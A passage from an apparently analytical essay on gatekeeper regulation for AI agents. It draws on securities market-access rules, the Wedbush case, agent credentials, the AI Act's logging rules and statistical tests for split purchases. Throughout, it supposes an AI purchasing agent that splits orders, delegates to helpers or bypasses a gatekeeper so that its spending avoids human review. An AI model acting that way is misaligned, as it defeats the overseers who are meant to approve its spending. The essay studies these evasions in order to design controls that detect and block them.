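Several firms argued that the exchanges should run the checks, since every order ends up there. The SEC welcomed checks by exchanges as an addition but kept the main duty with brokers. This is the better choice for catching split orders, because an exchange sees only the orders that reach it, while a broker can add up one customer's orders across all exchanges.

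### Wedbush and its customers' customers

The rule's effect depends on whether the gatekeeper checks the trades it lets through. The SEC (2014) found that Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker and one of the five largest firms by volume on Nasdaq, had not checked them. From July 2011, when most of the rule took effect, until at least January 2013, about 50 customers with sponsored access traded an average of 10 billion shares a month through the firm.

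Four-fifths of these customers used trading software that they owned or leased from someone else. The software had filters against illegal orders, but customers could adjust the filters or switch them off. Wedbush had emails from the software suppliers falsely stating that Wedbush had exclusive control, but it had no contract with them. One of its largest customers twice turned on a type of order that Wedbush had not authorised.

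Wedbush's annual review was also inadequate. On a Friday in March 2012, a compliance officer asked two internal auditors to examine five areas of the business. Their report, dated the following Monday, had one page on high-frequency trading and did not mention the Market Access Rule. The firm's president then certified that Wedbush complied with the rule.

The most serious problem was that some customers had customers of their own. One had thousands of foreign traders, essentially anonymous to Wedbush, trading through a single account. Wedbush ran background checks on the people in charge of such accounts and left them to vet the traders. Some traders had more than one identifier. If a customer disabled a trader for suspicious activity, Wedbush could not stop that person from coming back under a new identifier, through the same customer or another. A company that can start a new copy of its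 purchasing agent whenever the old one reaches its limit poses the same problem.

Other brokers also had such accounts. In an alert to brokers, the SEC described master accounts that customers divide among so many traders that neither the customer nor the broker may know who is trading. The SEC accepted that the arrangement has legitimate uses but said some customers may use it to avoid regulation.

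The Market Access Rule deals with this through a narrow exception to exclusive control. After a thorough investigation, a gatekeeper can use a written contract to assign specific regulatory checks to another registered broker that stands between it and the ultimate customer and knows that customer better. The gatekeeper keeps control of the credit limits and remains responsible for the whole system. Wedbush tried to use the exception, but its standard agreements did not specify which checks were being assigned and mixed up the broker assigning duties with the one receiving them. Some of the brokers it relied on were customers trading their own money. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff later advised that a gatekeeper cannot assign checks to a broker that trades for its own account.

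Wedbush admitted the violations, accepted a censure, agreed to hire an independent consultant and paid $2,447,043. This settlement may not have been much of a deterrent. The division that ran the business was the parent company's most profitable operation, and the two executives responsible received bonuses that depended partly on the division's profits. A gatekeeper that earns more when more orders pass has a reason not to look closely, and a rule for AI would have to account for that.

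### The same steps for an AI agent

Suppose a law required AI agents to place all business equipment orders through a certified gatekeeper, such as a bank, a marketplace or a specialist firm. A human at the buying company would have to review any order that brought the company's spending since the last review to 10,000 euros or more.

The agent first presents an identifier. Since an AI agent is not a legal entity, someone has to link it to a person or company that is. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding and compare it to registering a car under its driver's name. They would give each running copy of an agent its own identifier, because two copies of the same software can have different users and behave differently.

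The agent also has to prove what it may do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a design in which a human owner issues a digital credential that names one agent, its permissions and an expiry date. The credential can end early if the agent misbehaves. In *Provable Authority* (2026), Blackburn, Hines and colleagues describe a more detailed record designed by ChainIT, the company they run. The record includes the agent's purpose, the parties it may deal with, its limits per transaction and in total, and whether it may pass its authority to another agent.

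The gatekeeper then checks the certificate and adds the order to the company's total. Blackburn and colleagues propose that it reserve the amount before approving the order, so that two simultaneous orders cannot use the same allowance. In the split purchase, the second order would take the total past the threshold, so the gatekeeper sends it to a human at the company.

If the human approves, the gatekeeper places the order. In the ChainIT design, the approval applies only to a code computed from the transaction's details, so an agent that changes the payee or the amount, for example, needs a new approval. Finally, the gatekeeper records the order, the authority behind it, the total at that moment and the outcome.

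These safeguards fail if the agent can go around the gatekeeper. An agent that knows the company's card number, for example, has the equivalent of naked access. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes MiniScope, a system that addresses this by leaving reusable credentials with an intermediary, which handles the agent's requests without showing it the credentials.

In the routed purchase, the outside agent has to use a gatekeeper too. If it presents authority from the company, the gatekeeper counts the 42,000 euros against the company, and a human there reviews the order. If it claims to be buying for its own operator, a human at the operator reviews the order instead, and may not know why the machines are wanted. The gatekeeper guarantees a human review in both cases, but a look-through rule is still needed to make sure the right person does it.

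An agent may also delegate parts of a task to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* reports that some systems use cryptography to ensure that an agent can never pass on more authority than it has. The agent could still get around a spending limit by splitting the spending among helpers. If it were allowed to spend 9,000 euros, it could give five helpers a limit of 8,400 each, and together they could spend 42,000. To prevent this, the helpers' limits would have to add up to no more than the agent's own, like the SEC's $200,000 limits, or all the helpers' spending would have to count toward one shared total.

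Another system in the survey, Bounded Agents, tracks the history and budget of a whole session so it can reject prohibited combinations of actions. A gatekeeper with this history might stop the pair of exports that together link patients' names to their diagnoses.

### How much of this exists

Most of the components exist as designs or early products, but agents have no common system for proving who they are. *AIP* (2026) points out that the two dominant agent protocols, one for using tools and one for working with other agents, specify how agents communicate but don't establish their identities. Under the second, A2A, an agent describes itself on a "card" that nobody has to verify.

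A gatekeeper also cannot recognise an agent by its behaviour because, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains, the same prompt may lead an agent to act differently each time. Engineers working on standards have mostly responded by giving agents certificates, as they do for other software, and some proposals tie the certificate to a human or corporate owner.

Companies that sell agent platforms increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in a different format, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). The different formats limit the identifiers' usefulness because, as Chan and colleagues note, an identifier helps only if other parties can recognise it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on identity and authorisation for agents, and its AI Agent Standards Initiative also covers security evaluation and interoperability. NIST's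 standards are generally voluntary, so a law would still be needed to require their use.

Singapore's government published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to restrict which tools and systems an agent can reach, to give agents identities that make their actions traceable, and to decide in advance which actions need human approval. The framework is guidance and does not require an independent gatekeeper. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a separate document by researchers, calls for credentials that expire, cover only stated tasks and cannot pass from one agent to another. It also calls for cloud platforms to tie each credential to a particular computing environment, so that a stolen one would not work elsewhere. Organisations would still have to decide what happens to a credential when an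 agent keeps running after its user logs off.

Cloud providers could be gatekeepers for computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks, and providers would have to stop dealing with any that did not. This addresses the problem of customers' customers more directly than the Market Access Rule does. As of early December 2026, the department is not known to have finalized the proposal.

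### What the AI Act requires in the records

A gatekeeper's records are useful only if someone can tell which entries belong together. The AI Act's logging rules do little to ensure this. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

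Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider decides which events to log to serve the Act's purposes. The table compares these rules with what a controller would need to connect five orders.

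| Field | Use in linking actions | Does Article 12 name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Shows which actions fall within the same period | Only for remote biometric identification |
| Person or company the agent acts for | Attributes actions by different agents to one party | No |
| Running copy, and the agent that started it | Connects copies and helpers | No |
| Instruction or authorisation | Connects actions that carry out one request | No |
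| Value or quantity | Allows a total | No |
| Supplier or other counterparty | Connects orders to the same firm | No |
| Human reviewer and decision | Shows what a human saw and approved | Partly, and only for remote biometric identification |

The reference to an instruction is the most valuable of these. If all five orders carry the number of the instruction that led to them, a controller can connect them without guessing at anyone's plan. The reference is also easy to record, because the software already has the instruction when it places the order. It would not help if the operator issued five separate instructions, so the controller also needs the identities of the company and the supplier.

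Six months may also be too short. If the agent places one order every 60 days, the company could delete the record of the first before the agent places the fifth, 240 days later. US brokers must keep communications about their business for three years. Wedbush failed to keep some of its customers' trading instructions, and its staff could not later tell which orders were of a type subject to special legal conditions. A sensible minimum for AI logs would be the length of the aggregation window plus enough time for an investigation.

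None of these duties applies before December 2027, and they will not cover the purchasing agent even then, because it is not a high-risk system.

The logs may also end up in several places, because each provider or deployer keeps only those under its control, and the Act does not require them to use a common reference. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that the Act barely considers the cloud and model platforms now between developers and users, although these could be crucial for monitoring risks and sharing information. They want every company in the chain to be required to share what the others need once a system is in use. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of their project, though their proposal would give such companies more duties.

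### Developers' rules on resale

AI developers already control access to their models by contract. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from reselling its services without approval, and OpenAI's business terms have barred customers from buying, selling or transferring the keys that give software access to its models. Both companies also limit the countries they serve.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its limits to companies controlled by owners in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever the companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned by firms from those places, a test close to the one in the US affiliates rule. Anthropic said firms from those places had kept using its models through subsidiaries in other countries.

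A rule against reselling access to a model has to allow for the many customers who build a product on the model and sell that. It should distinguish customers who add something of their own and know their users from those who only pass access along. That line can be hard to draw, and the developer has the same problem as Wedbush, because it sees its customer's account but not the people behind it. The developer could require large customers to identify each user by a stable code instead of a name. It could then notice when one user accounts for most of the traffic, or when a banned user's pattern of use reappears elsewhere.

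These private rules do not replace a legal duty. A developer writes them to suit itself, can change or waive them, and may have commercial reasons for excluding someone. It also has no obligation to check whether a company using an agent needs to review the agent's purchase. But a legislator could learn from these rules, because developers already have to decide whom to exclude and what evidence to ask for.

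### Objections to gatekeepers

The SEC estimated that a broker would spend about $51,000 on average to build or upgrade a system that checks every order, and $47,300 a year to maintain it. Two commenters thought this was far too low and said that buying such systems from outside would cost more than $1 million or $2 million a year. The SEC answered that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had much of what they needed. That answer would not work for AI agents, since few companies have such a system today. Delay should be less of a problem, though. Some trading strategies fail if an order arrives a few thousandths of a second late, but the same delay would not matter for an order for a packing machine. For purchasing, the main expense would be human reviews, and the amount would depend on where the regulator sets the threshold.

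Gatekeepers also gain power over everyone who needs them. If three large platforms controlled all purchases by AI agents, they could charge what they liked, refuse customers and study their competitors' orders. The SEC expected its rule to hurt some small firms, which had used larger brokers' access to get lower fees and faster trading. It considered the harm justified, partly because only 21 of the 1,095 brokers that belonged to an exchange were small businesses.

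The usual remedy for concentration is to certify many gatekeepers. The SEC expected its rule to cover about 1,375 brokers, so a customer turned away by one could try another. This also helps customers who were turned away for good reason, and gatekeepers may compete for business by checking less. A regulator can reduce these problems by setting the same minimum checks for all gatekeepers, inspecting them, and requiring them to share the identifiers of agents they have disabled. Customers would need a right to challenge a refusal, because a mistake does much more damage when gatekeepers share it.

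A gatekeeper's records also raise privacy concerns because they would reveal what a company buys, from whom and when. Chan and colleagues reply that an agent can be linked to a legal identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. The SEC similarly expects brokers to restrict trading reports to the staff who need them for surveillance. To add up a company's orders, a gatekeeper needs only a code that stays the same from one order to the next, not a name. Using codes protects the company from casual snooping, but not if someone steals both the orders and the key to the codes.

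The most difficult objection concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No developer can close an account or keep a log for such a model, so a rule that made model developers the only gatekeepers would not cover it. The rule would also give operators a reason to switch to open-weight models to avoid the checks.

The answer is to place the gatekeeper where the action takes effect. A US exchange accepts orders only from its members, regardless of who wrote the customer's trading program. Similarly, a bank could refuse a payment from any agent without valid proof of authority, whether the agent runs on a commercial model or a downloaded one. Chan and colleagues compare this to the way web browsers warn users about sites without a secure connection.

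That works for payments, trades and orders, which all need another party's cooperation. But an agent can delete records on its own company's servers without anyone else's cooperation. The company can still put a check in front of its database, and Chan and colleagues note that tools for overseeing an agent or undoing its actions are useful even if few others adopt them. But the company would then control the gatekeeper that is supposed to check it, an arrangement the SEC refused to accept from brokers' customers. For such actions, a regulator would have to rely on outside audits.

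## Statistical signs of splitting

An outside auditor checking a year of a company's purchases may find 75,000 orders and no record of anyone planning to split one. The order amounts are still a good place to start. If the 10,000-euro review threshold had no effect on buyers, orders of 9,800 euros would be about as common as orders of 10,200. If buyers are avoiding review, there will be too many orders just below the threshold and too few just above it.

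This sign is easy to look for because it takes only a list of purchase amounts. It can show that a threshold is changing what buyers do, but not who is splitting purchases, or even whether anyone is. To find individual cases, a controller has to compare orders with each other, which produces many false alarms if splitting is rare.

### The density test

The usual test comes from the economist Justin McCrary. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, imagines a doctor who plans to give a drug to the heart patients in waiting room A and a placebo to those in room B. If the patients find out, room A will become crowded. (A journal published the paper in 2008, so economists usually cite it by that year.)

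The test compares the density of cases, meaning how thickly they lie along the scale, on the two sides of a cutoff:

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

Here f₊ is the density just above the cutoff and f₋ is the density just below it. A value of zero means there is no jump. A negative value means the density drops at the cutoff, as it would if buyers were avoiding a review.

To estimate the two densities, the analyst counts the cases in narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff. The analyst then fits a separate line to the counts on each side, giving the most weight to the bins nearest the cutoff, and reads off the height of each line at the cutoff. When McCrary ran the test on simulated data with no jump, the test gave a false positive about 4 to 7 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent that statisticians normally accept.

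A simplified version needs only two counts. Suppose the ledger has 240 orders in the band just below 10,000 euros and 60 in an equally wide band starting at 10,000. Then

θ ≈ ln(60/240) = −1.39

and the approximate standard error, which measures how much the figure could vary by chance, is

√(1/60 + 1/240) = 0.14

The estimate is almost ten standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Allowing for the usual margin of error, orders are 3 to 5.3 times as common just below the threshold as just above it.

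The short version leaves out other reasons for a fuller lower band. Small orders are normally more common than large ones, which would make it somewhat fuller even without a threshold. Suppose we estimate from the rest of the ledger that, without a threshold, there would have been 110 orders in the lower band and 100 in the upper one. That slope accounts for only −0.10 of the −1.39. McCrary's fitted lines allow for the slope, but not for rounding or budgets. Suppliers like prices such as 9,900 euros, and a department with exactly 10,000 euros to spend will tend to spend nearly all of it.

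The standard error also assumes that the orders are independent. If an agent places orders in batches, 240 orders may represent far fewer decisions, and the true standard error is larger. If it were five times as large, at 0.72, the same result could just about be chance.

Even a perfect estimate could not identify an offender. In this example, the lower band has 130 more orders than the 110 expected, but an auditor cannot tell from the count which orders are the extra ones. An auditor who accused every buyer in the band would be wrong almost half the time.

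A jump doesn't have to mean misconduct either. McCrary applied the test to votes in the US House of Representatives from 1857 to 2004 and found that bills were 2.6 times as likely to pass by one or two votes as to fail by one or two. Members trade votes, and party leaders prefer to hold votes they expect to win. He found no jump in elections to the House, where nobody can coordinate the voters so precisely.

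### Czech contracts before and after a new threshold

Rounding is easier to rule out if there are records from before the threshold existed. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) uses such records from the Czech Republic. A reform there in July 2006 let public authorities invite at least five firms they chose to bid, instead of opening the competition to everyone, if they expected a contract to cost less than a set amount. For construction, the limit was 20 million crowns, about 1 million dollars.

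The version of the study in Palguta (2016) covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. Before the reform, the expected values of construction contracts clustered slightly at about every million crowns. Afterwards, a large spike appeared just below the limit of 20 million. There were 581 more construction contracts within 750,000 crowns below the limit than expected from a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the data. McCrary's test gave −3.29, meaning contracts were about 27 times as common just below the limit as just above it.

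For goods the test gave only −0.46, meaning contracts just below the threshold were about 1.6 times as common as those just above it. This is probably because anyone can look up the price of a computer, while the cost of a building depends on an engineer's estimate. Across construction, goods and services, the excess came to 1,364 contracts, or 11 percent of those awarded under the new procedure. Comparing the years before and after the reform, which removes the effect of rounding, gave smaller estimates but still showed a clear jump. The spike also stayed at 20 million crowns while building costs rose, so it did not come from a common type of project that happened to cost that much.

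The reform also made construction contracts just below the limit about three times as likely to go to firms whose owners could remain anonymous. Those firms charged more, relative to the expected cost, than other winners of similar contracts. Palguta had no data on the quality of the work and so could not estimate how much public money was wasted, but a wish to save paperwork does not easily explain the shift toward firms with hidden owners.

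None of this shows how officials got below the limit. Cutting a 21-million-crown estimate to 19.9 million adds to the spike, and so does dividing a 39-million-crown project in two.

### Splitting or shrinking in Colombia

Two recent studies of Colombia tried to separate these methods. Colombian thresholds help because they depend on the buyer's budget and change every January with the minimum wage, while round numbers do not change.

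*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) examined public purchasing from 2015 to 2026. It found 49,631 more purchases at or just below the threshold for the simplest procedure than a smooth curve would predict. This excess was equal to 86 percent of all purchases in the last 5 percent below the threshold. About a quarter of the excess was exactly at the threshold, where the law still allows the simple procedure. The spike moved with the threshold each year, and buyers' purchases did not cluster at thresholds that applied only to other buyers. Consulting contracts showed no spike at a higher threshold that does not apply to them.

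They then looked for splitting directly by searching for each small purchase's "siblings", meaning other purchases by the same body, in the same product family, within 45 days. Purchases just below the threshold were no more likely to have a sibling than other small purchases, but they were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one from the same supplier, on a base of 2 percent. Splitting existed, but by this measure it explained little of the spike.

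Using a stricter rule, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, reached a similar result for national bodies. They treated contracts as split if the same buyer offered them within seven days and they were of the same type, similar in length and within 30 percent of each other in value. Of 931 excess contracts below the lower threshold, 124 (13 percent) met these criteria. The rest looked like single contracts whose estimated value the buyer had reduced. They report that splitting a contract is illegal in Colombia, but reducing its estimate is not.

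Both rules detect only fairly obvious splitting. Ivars and Olave Cruz call their method naive, because a careful official could vary the contract sizes or spread the contracts over the year. They believe splitting is more common at the higher threshold, but they infer this mainly from the shape of the distribution, and their direct count found no excess of split contracts there.

Counting the purchases missing above the threshold can also help distinguish trimming from splitting. A buyer who trims a purchase from 10,400 euros to 9,900 removes one order from just above the threshold and adds one just below. A buyer who splits a purchase of 42,000 euros removes one order from far above the threshold and adds several small ones. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the purchases missing between the lower threshold and one and a half times its value came to only 31 percent of the excess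 below that threshold, so trimming cannot explain all of the excess. The rest could be pieces of much larger purchases that the sibling test missed, or purchases that buyers used to make through another procedure. Ivars and Olave Cruz found that the missing and excess contracts nearly matched, and the newer study has not fully explained the difference.

The newer study also found that 46 percent of the purchases kept below the higher threshold later exceeded it, because Colombian law lets a buyer enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it. A purchasing rule that checks an order only once would have the same weakness. The controller should recalculate the total value whenever someone amends an order.

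### Companies that lawfully stay small

Activity below a threshold can rise even when nobody splits anything, as happened with US mergers. Companies must notify the authorities before a merger only if the deal is large enough. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a reform that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum from 15 million to 50 million dollars. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group. He attributed almost all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

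Wollmann used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, rather than a density test. This is good evidence that the threshold influenced which deals companies made, but Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that more mergers do not in themselves prove harm to competition.

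Later research supplied that evidence for the kidney dialysis industry. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt mergers between dialysis providers almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse. Requiring companies to report all of these mergers between 1996 and 2017 would have cost about $10 million and produced benefits of roughly $2 billion.

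A company that buys one clinic for 20 million dollars has made a small purchase and hasn't split a larger one, so a ban on splitting would not help. If small deals do serious harm, legislators should lower the threshold or let the authority review deals below it. A company that buys thirty clinics one after another is a harder case. Each deal is complete in itself, but together they may affect patients in the same way as one large merger. An aggregation rule, which counts the deals together, could cover them without any finding of bad faith.

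For the purchasing agent, several kinds of behaviour can fill the band just below 10,000 euros, and only one of them is splitting.

| What the buyer did | Effect on the distribution | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Split a large purchase | More orders below, one fewer far above | Related orders close together |
| Bought a cheaper machine | One more order below, one fewer above | A delivery that matches the order |
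| Understated the price | One more order below, one fewer above | A later invoice or amendment above 10,000 euros |
| Spent a fixed budget of 10,000 euros | A spike that stays put if the threshold moves | The budget |
| Paid a common catalogue price | A spike at that price among all buyers | The supplier's price list |

### Purchases by agents and computing power for models

The density test should work well for AI agents because they make so many purchases. A company could also run an experiment that would be awkward with human buyers, giving half the copies of its agent a stricter threshold of 8,000 euros for a month and leaving the others at 10,000. If the first group's orders begin to cluster below 8,000, the agent is reacting to the threshold, whether or not anyone told it to. The company can then correct the agent before an auditor raises the issue.

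The test is much less useful for AI models near a computing threshold. None of the studies above covers AI models, and a study of them would have few cases to count. Suppose eight models fell just below 10^25 operations and two just above. The log difference would again be −1.39, but the standard error would be 0.79 instead of 0.14. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, a division at least this uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time.

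A cluster of reported figures might reflect how providers estimate rather than how they train, because the European Commission allows a 30 percent margin for estimates. A developer may also stop at 9 × 10^24 operations because it ran out of money or because a smaller model was good enough. An official who suspects a particular developer would learn more from its training records than from any distribution of reported figures.

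### Finding individual cases

The density test could miss the split purchase. Orders of 8,400 euros are well below the band from 9,500 to 10,000, so they add nothing to the spike. To find them, a controller has to look for orders that belong to the same purchase.

The search first collects all orders placed for the same company, whichever agent placed them. It then groups orders that share a purpose, a supplier or other counterparty, and a time period. It drops any group that totals less than 10,000 euros or that a human has already approved as a whole. It ranks the remaining groups by how strongly their orders are connected and sends the strongest cases to a reviewer, with the orders, their total and the reason for the match.

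The five machines would rank high. They come from one supplier within 41 days, they go to the same building, and their total is more than four times the threshold. Twelve monthly orders of printer paper at 900 euros each also share a supplier and a purpose, and together they exceed 10,000 euros, but they are regular and nobody would normally buy a year's paper at once. A ranking based only on the total and the supplier would not distinguish the two cases.

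The reviewer needs to see the orders and any changes to the rules. IACRC's *Red Flag*, a guide for fraud investigators, describes project officials who raise the limit for contracts awarded without competition from $50,000 to $100,000. Someone who can edit an agent's settings could raise its threshold in the same way, and no order would then look suspicious. The company should record every change to the threshold and have someone outside the purchasing team approve it.

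Ordinary business produces many matches. In the Colombian data, about 2 percent of small purchases had a match from the same supplier, compared with about 2.6 percent of those just below the threshold. So even among these more suspicious purchases, roughly three out of four matches were probably a buyer returning to a familiar supplier.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a regulator's software forms one million groups of related orders, of which 1,000 are split purchases. The detector catches 90 percent of the split purchases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,000 innocent groups. That produces 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 8 percent of the 10,890 alarms are correct.

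In general, the share of alarms that are right is

(p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of groups that are truly split (the base rate), s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent groups that it flags. When p is very small, f matters far more than s. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the original detector | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
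|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Catch every split purchase | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Wrongly flag 0.1% instead of 1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Search only 100,000 groups, which include 800 of the splits | 720 | 992 | 42% |
| Add a second check that keeps 90% of true alarms and clears 95% of false ones | 810 | 500 | 62% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth helps a great deal, while catching every split purchase hardly helps. Searching only in the right place also helps a great deal, but it misses 280 split purchases instead of 100.

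The original detector gives a reviewer eleven false alarms for every true one. A reviewer who has just cleared ten harmless groups is likely to clear the next one quickly too, so the real catch rate may soon fall below 90 percent. Because only one alarm in twelve is correct, an alarm is a reason to ask the buyer a question but a poor reason to block an account or impose a fine.

### Making the alarms more reliable

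Linking orders more accurately is the most direct way to reduce false alarms. If the records include an instruction number for each order, software can avoid grouping orders that merely look alike. The supplier and date are still a useful backup for linking orders that have separate instructions.

The density test can help a regulator decide where to search. Paltseva and Spagnolo, in *Buyer Heterogeneity in Public Procurement*, found that in Sweden only certain types of public authority clustered below the EU threshold, and that these types varied by kind of contract and place. A regulator could start with the groups that cluster and spot-check the rest. It should not treat a buyer's membership in such a group as evidence against that buyer.

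Independent signs can narrow the search further. *Recurrent losers* (2026) examines public contracts in the Philippines for cover bidding, in which a firm submits a bid it intends to lose so that another firm's win looks competitive. In markets where the networks of suspected cover bidders were more interconnected, 20 percent of contracts had budgets no more than 5 percent below an official's approval limit, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. Because the two signs come from separate records of bids and budgets, finding both is more informative than finding either alone. But some clusters in the study matched no approval limit, so a spike is not always a sign of avoidance.

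Staged review reduces the time needed to handle the remaining alarms. If a full investigation takes an hour, investigating all 10,890 alarms would take 10,890 hours, or about a year's work for six people. Suppose a clerk first spends five minutes on each alarm, looking for an earlier approval or an obvious reason for separate orders. If the clerk does as well as the second check in the table, about 1,310 cases remain for full investigation, and the two stages together take roughly 2,200 hours. The clerk would wrongly clear 90 of the 900 split purchases, so a colleague should recheck a sample of the cleared cases.

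Reviewing alarms cannot show what the detector misses, so someone has to audit groups it did not flag. A simple random sample works badly when splitting is rare. Only 100 of the 989,110 unflagged groups are split, so a sample of 1,000 would have about a one-in-ten chance of including even one. Auditors would do better to sample groups with large totals or new suppliers more heavily than the rest.

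Random checks before purchase serve a different purpose, deterrence. If a human reviews a random 5 percent of orders below the threshold, there is about a 23 percent chance that they will review at least one part of a purchase split into five. Splitting it more finely raises that chance. For an agent placing 300 such orders a day, this means about 15 reviews daily, which is a real burden, but most would take a minute.

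Whistleblowers can explain the reason for the orders, which the ledger does not record. An engineer who saw the instruction "keep everything under 10,000" can confirm that the splitting was deliberate, which no analysis of amounts could do. Tips also make the original detector's alarms more reliable by narrowing the search to groups that are more likely to be split. If one in five of the groups named in tips is split, alarms about those groups would be right 96 percent of the time, assuming the detector performs as well on them as on the rest. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, so they should guide a search, not replace it. Tips may also become rarer when agents place the orders. If five clerks each place part of an order, five people may notice, but if one agent places all five parts, perhaps only the person who configured it knows.

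Institutions can find a purchase split across several platforms only by sharing records, because each platform sees just one part. Sharing also produces more coincidental matches, since a larger pool contains more companies with similar names and more unrelated orders for the same machine. Platforms should therefore match orders by a stable code for the company, and share amounts and dates before they share suspicions. If one platform passes on only a warning that a customer looks suspicious, the next may treat the warning as new evidence and count the same false alarm twice.

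## Intent, mistaken enforcement and penalties

Suppose a reviewer has checked the alarms and found the five orders of 8,400 euros, whose total no human approved. Whether this is enough for a penalty depends on what the rule requires an authority to prove.

### Purpose, effect and objective reasons

Under a purpose test, the authority must prove why the company divided the purchase, while an effect test only requires it to prove that the orders belonged together and that nobody reviewed them. An effect test can also follow EU procurement law and let the company justify the division with objective reasons.

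The results differ under two versions of the facts. In one, a manager told the agent to keep every order below 10,000 euros so that nobody would review it. In the other, nobody mentioned the review, and the agent placed five orders because the supplier ships one machine at a time.

| Test | Manager ordered the split | Supplier ships in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Breach, if the authority can prove the instruction | No breach |
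| Effect | Breach | Breach |
| Effect, with a defence of objective reasons | Breach | No breach, if the shipping explains the separate orders |

If the manager gave the instruction aloud, an authority may be unable to prove it, and the company would then escape the purpose test. The plain effect test avoids that problem but puts the second company in breach for following its supplier's timetable. Under the defence, the company must explain its actions, and it has the supplier's terms and its own emails as evidence.

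But a supplier can ship five machines on five dates under a single order, so the company should have to show that the supplier required separate orders, not just that the machines arrived separately.

### Ratzlaf's cashier's checks

US law on splitting cash transactions uses a purpose test. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the word "willfully", then in the statute, also required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the splitting was illegal.

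On 20 October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. An official explained that the casino had to report cash transactions over $10,000 but not cashier's checks, which banks draw on their own funds. The casino provided a limousine and an employee to take Ratzlaf to nearby banks.

The banks had the same reporting duty, so he bought checks of $9,500, each from a different bank. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one check each, then cancelled when staff said they would have to file a report. He paid off $76,000 of the debt this way, and a few weeks later gave three other people cash to buy more checks. Prosecutors did not claim that the cash came from crime.

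Ratzlaf admitted that he had divided the transactions to avoid the reports, but the statute set criminal penalties only for a person "willfully violating" the ban. The trial judge told the jury that to convict, it had to find that Ratzlaf knew of the banks' duty to report and intended to avoid it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that "willfully" had to add a further requirement, because the offence already included a purpose of evading the reports. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that he knew structuring was unlawful.

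The government had argued that nobody structures cash transactions innocently. Ginsburg responded with the example of a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. The government conceded that its reading would make this a crime. Other people might split deposits because they fear a report would attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also quoted an 1873 decision about a stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more, in which the Court saw nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques.

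In dissent, Justice Blackmun relied on the ordinary rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He reasoned that anyone who structures cash transactions to avoid a report already knows that the government regulates large ones. He also rejected the comparison with tax, writing that lawful avoidance is an established part of the tax system, but avoiding a report deprives the government of the information the report exists to provide. Splitting an action to stay below a review threshold is similar because, if it succeeds, no review takes place.

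Blackmun's reading would still have protected the company whose supplier ships in batches. He wrote that people are not structuring if they have legitimate business reasons for frequent transactions, or if the transactions are genuinely separate.

Blackmun predicted that the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority replied that juries could infer knowledge from conduct. Blackmun was closer to the truth in the short term. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the structuring offence effective 23 September 1994, about eight months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that a defendant meant to evade the reports, but not that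 the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell their customers about the ban on structuring, but it withdrew the plan a year later. Few customers who had received such a notice could have pleaded ignorance. A company can give its buyers a similar notice with one line on the screen where they instruct the agent.

### Seizures of lawfully earned money

Civil forfeiture lets the government take property connected with an offence without convicting the owner. It had never required wilfulness in structuring cases, and the IRS used it often. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, later reviewed these seizures.

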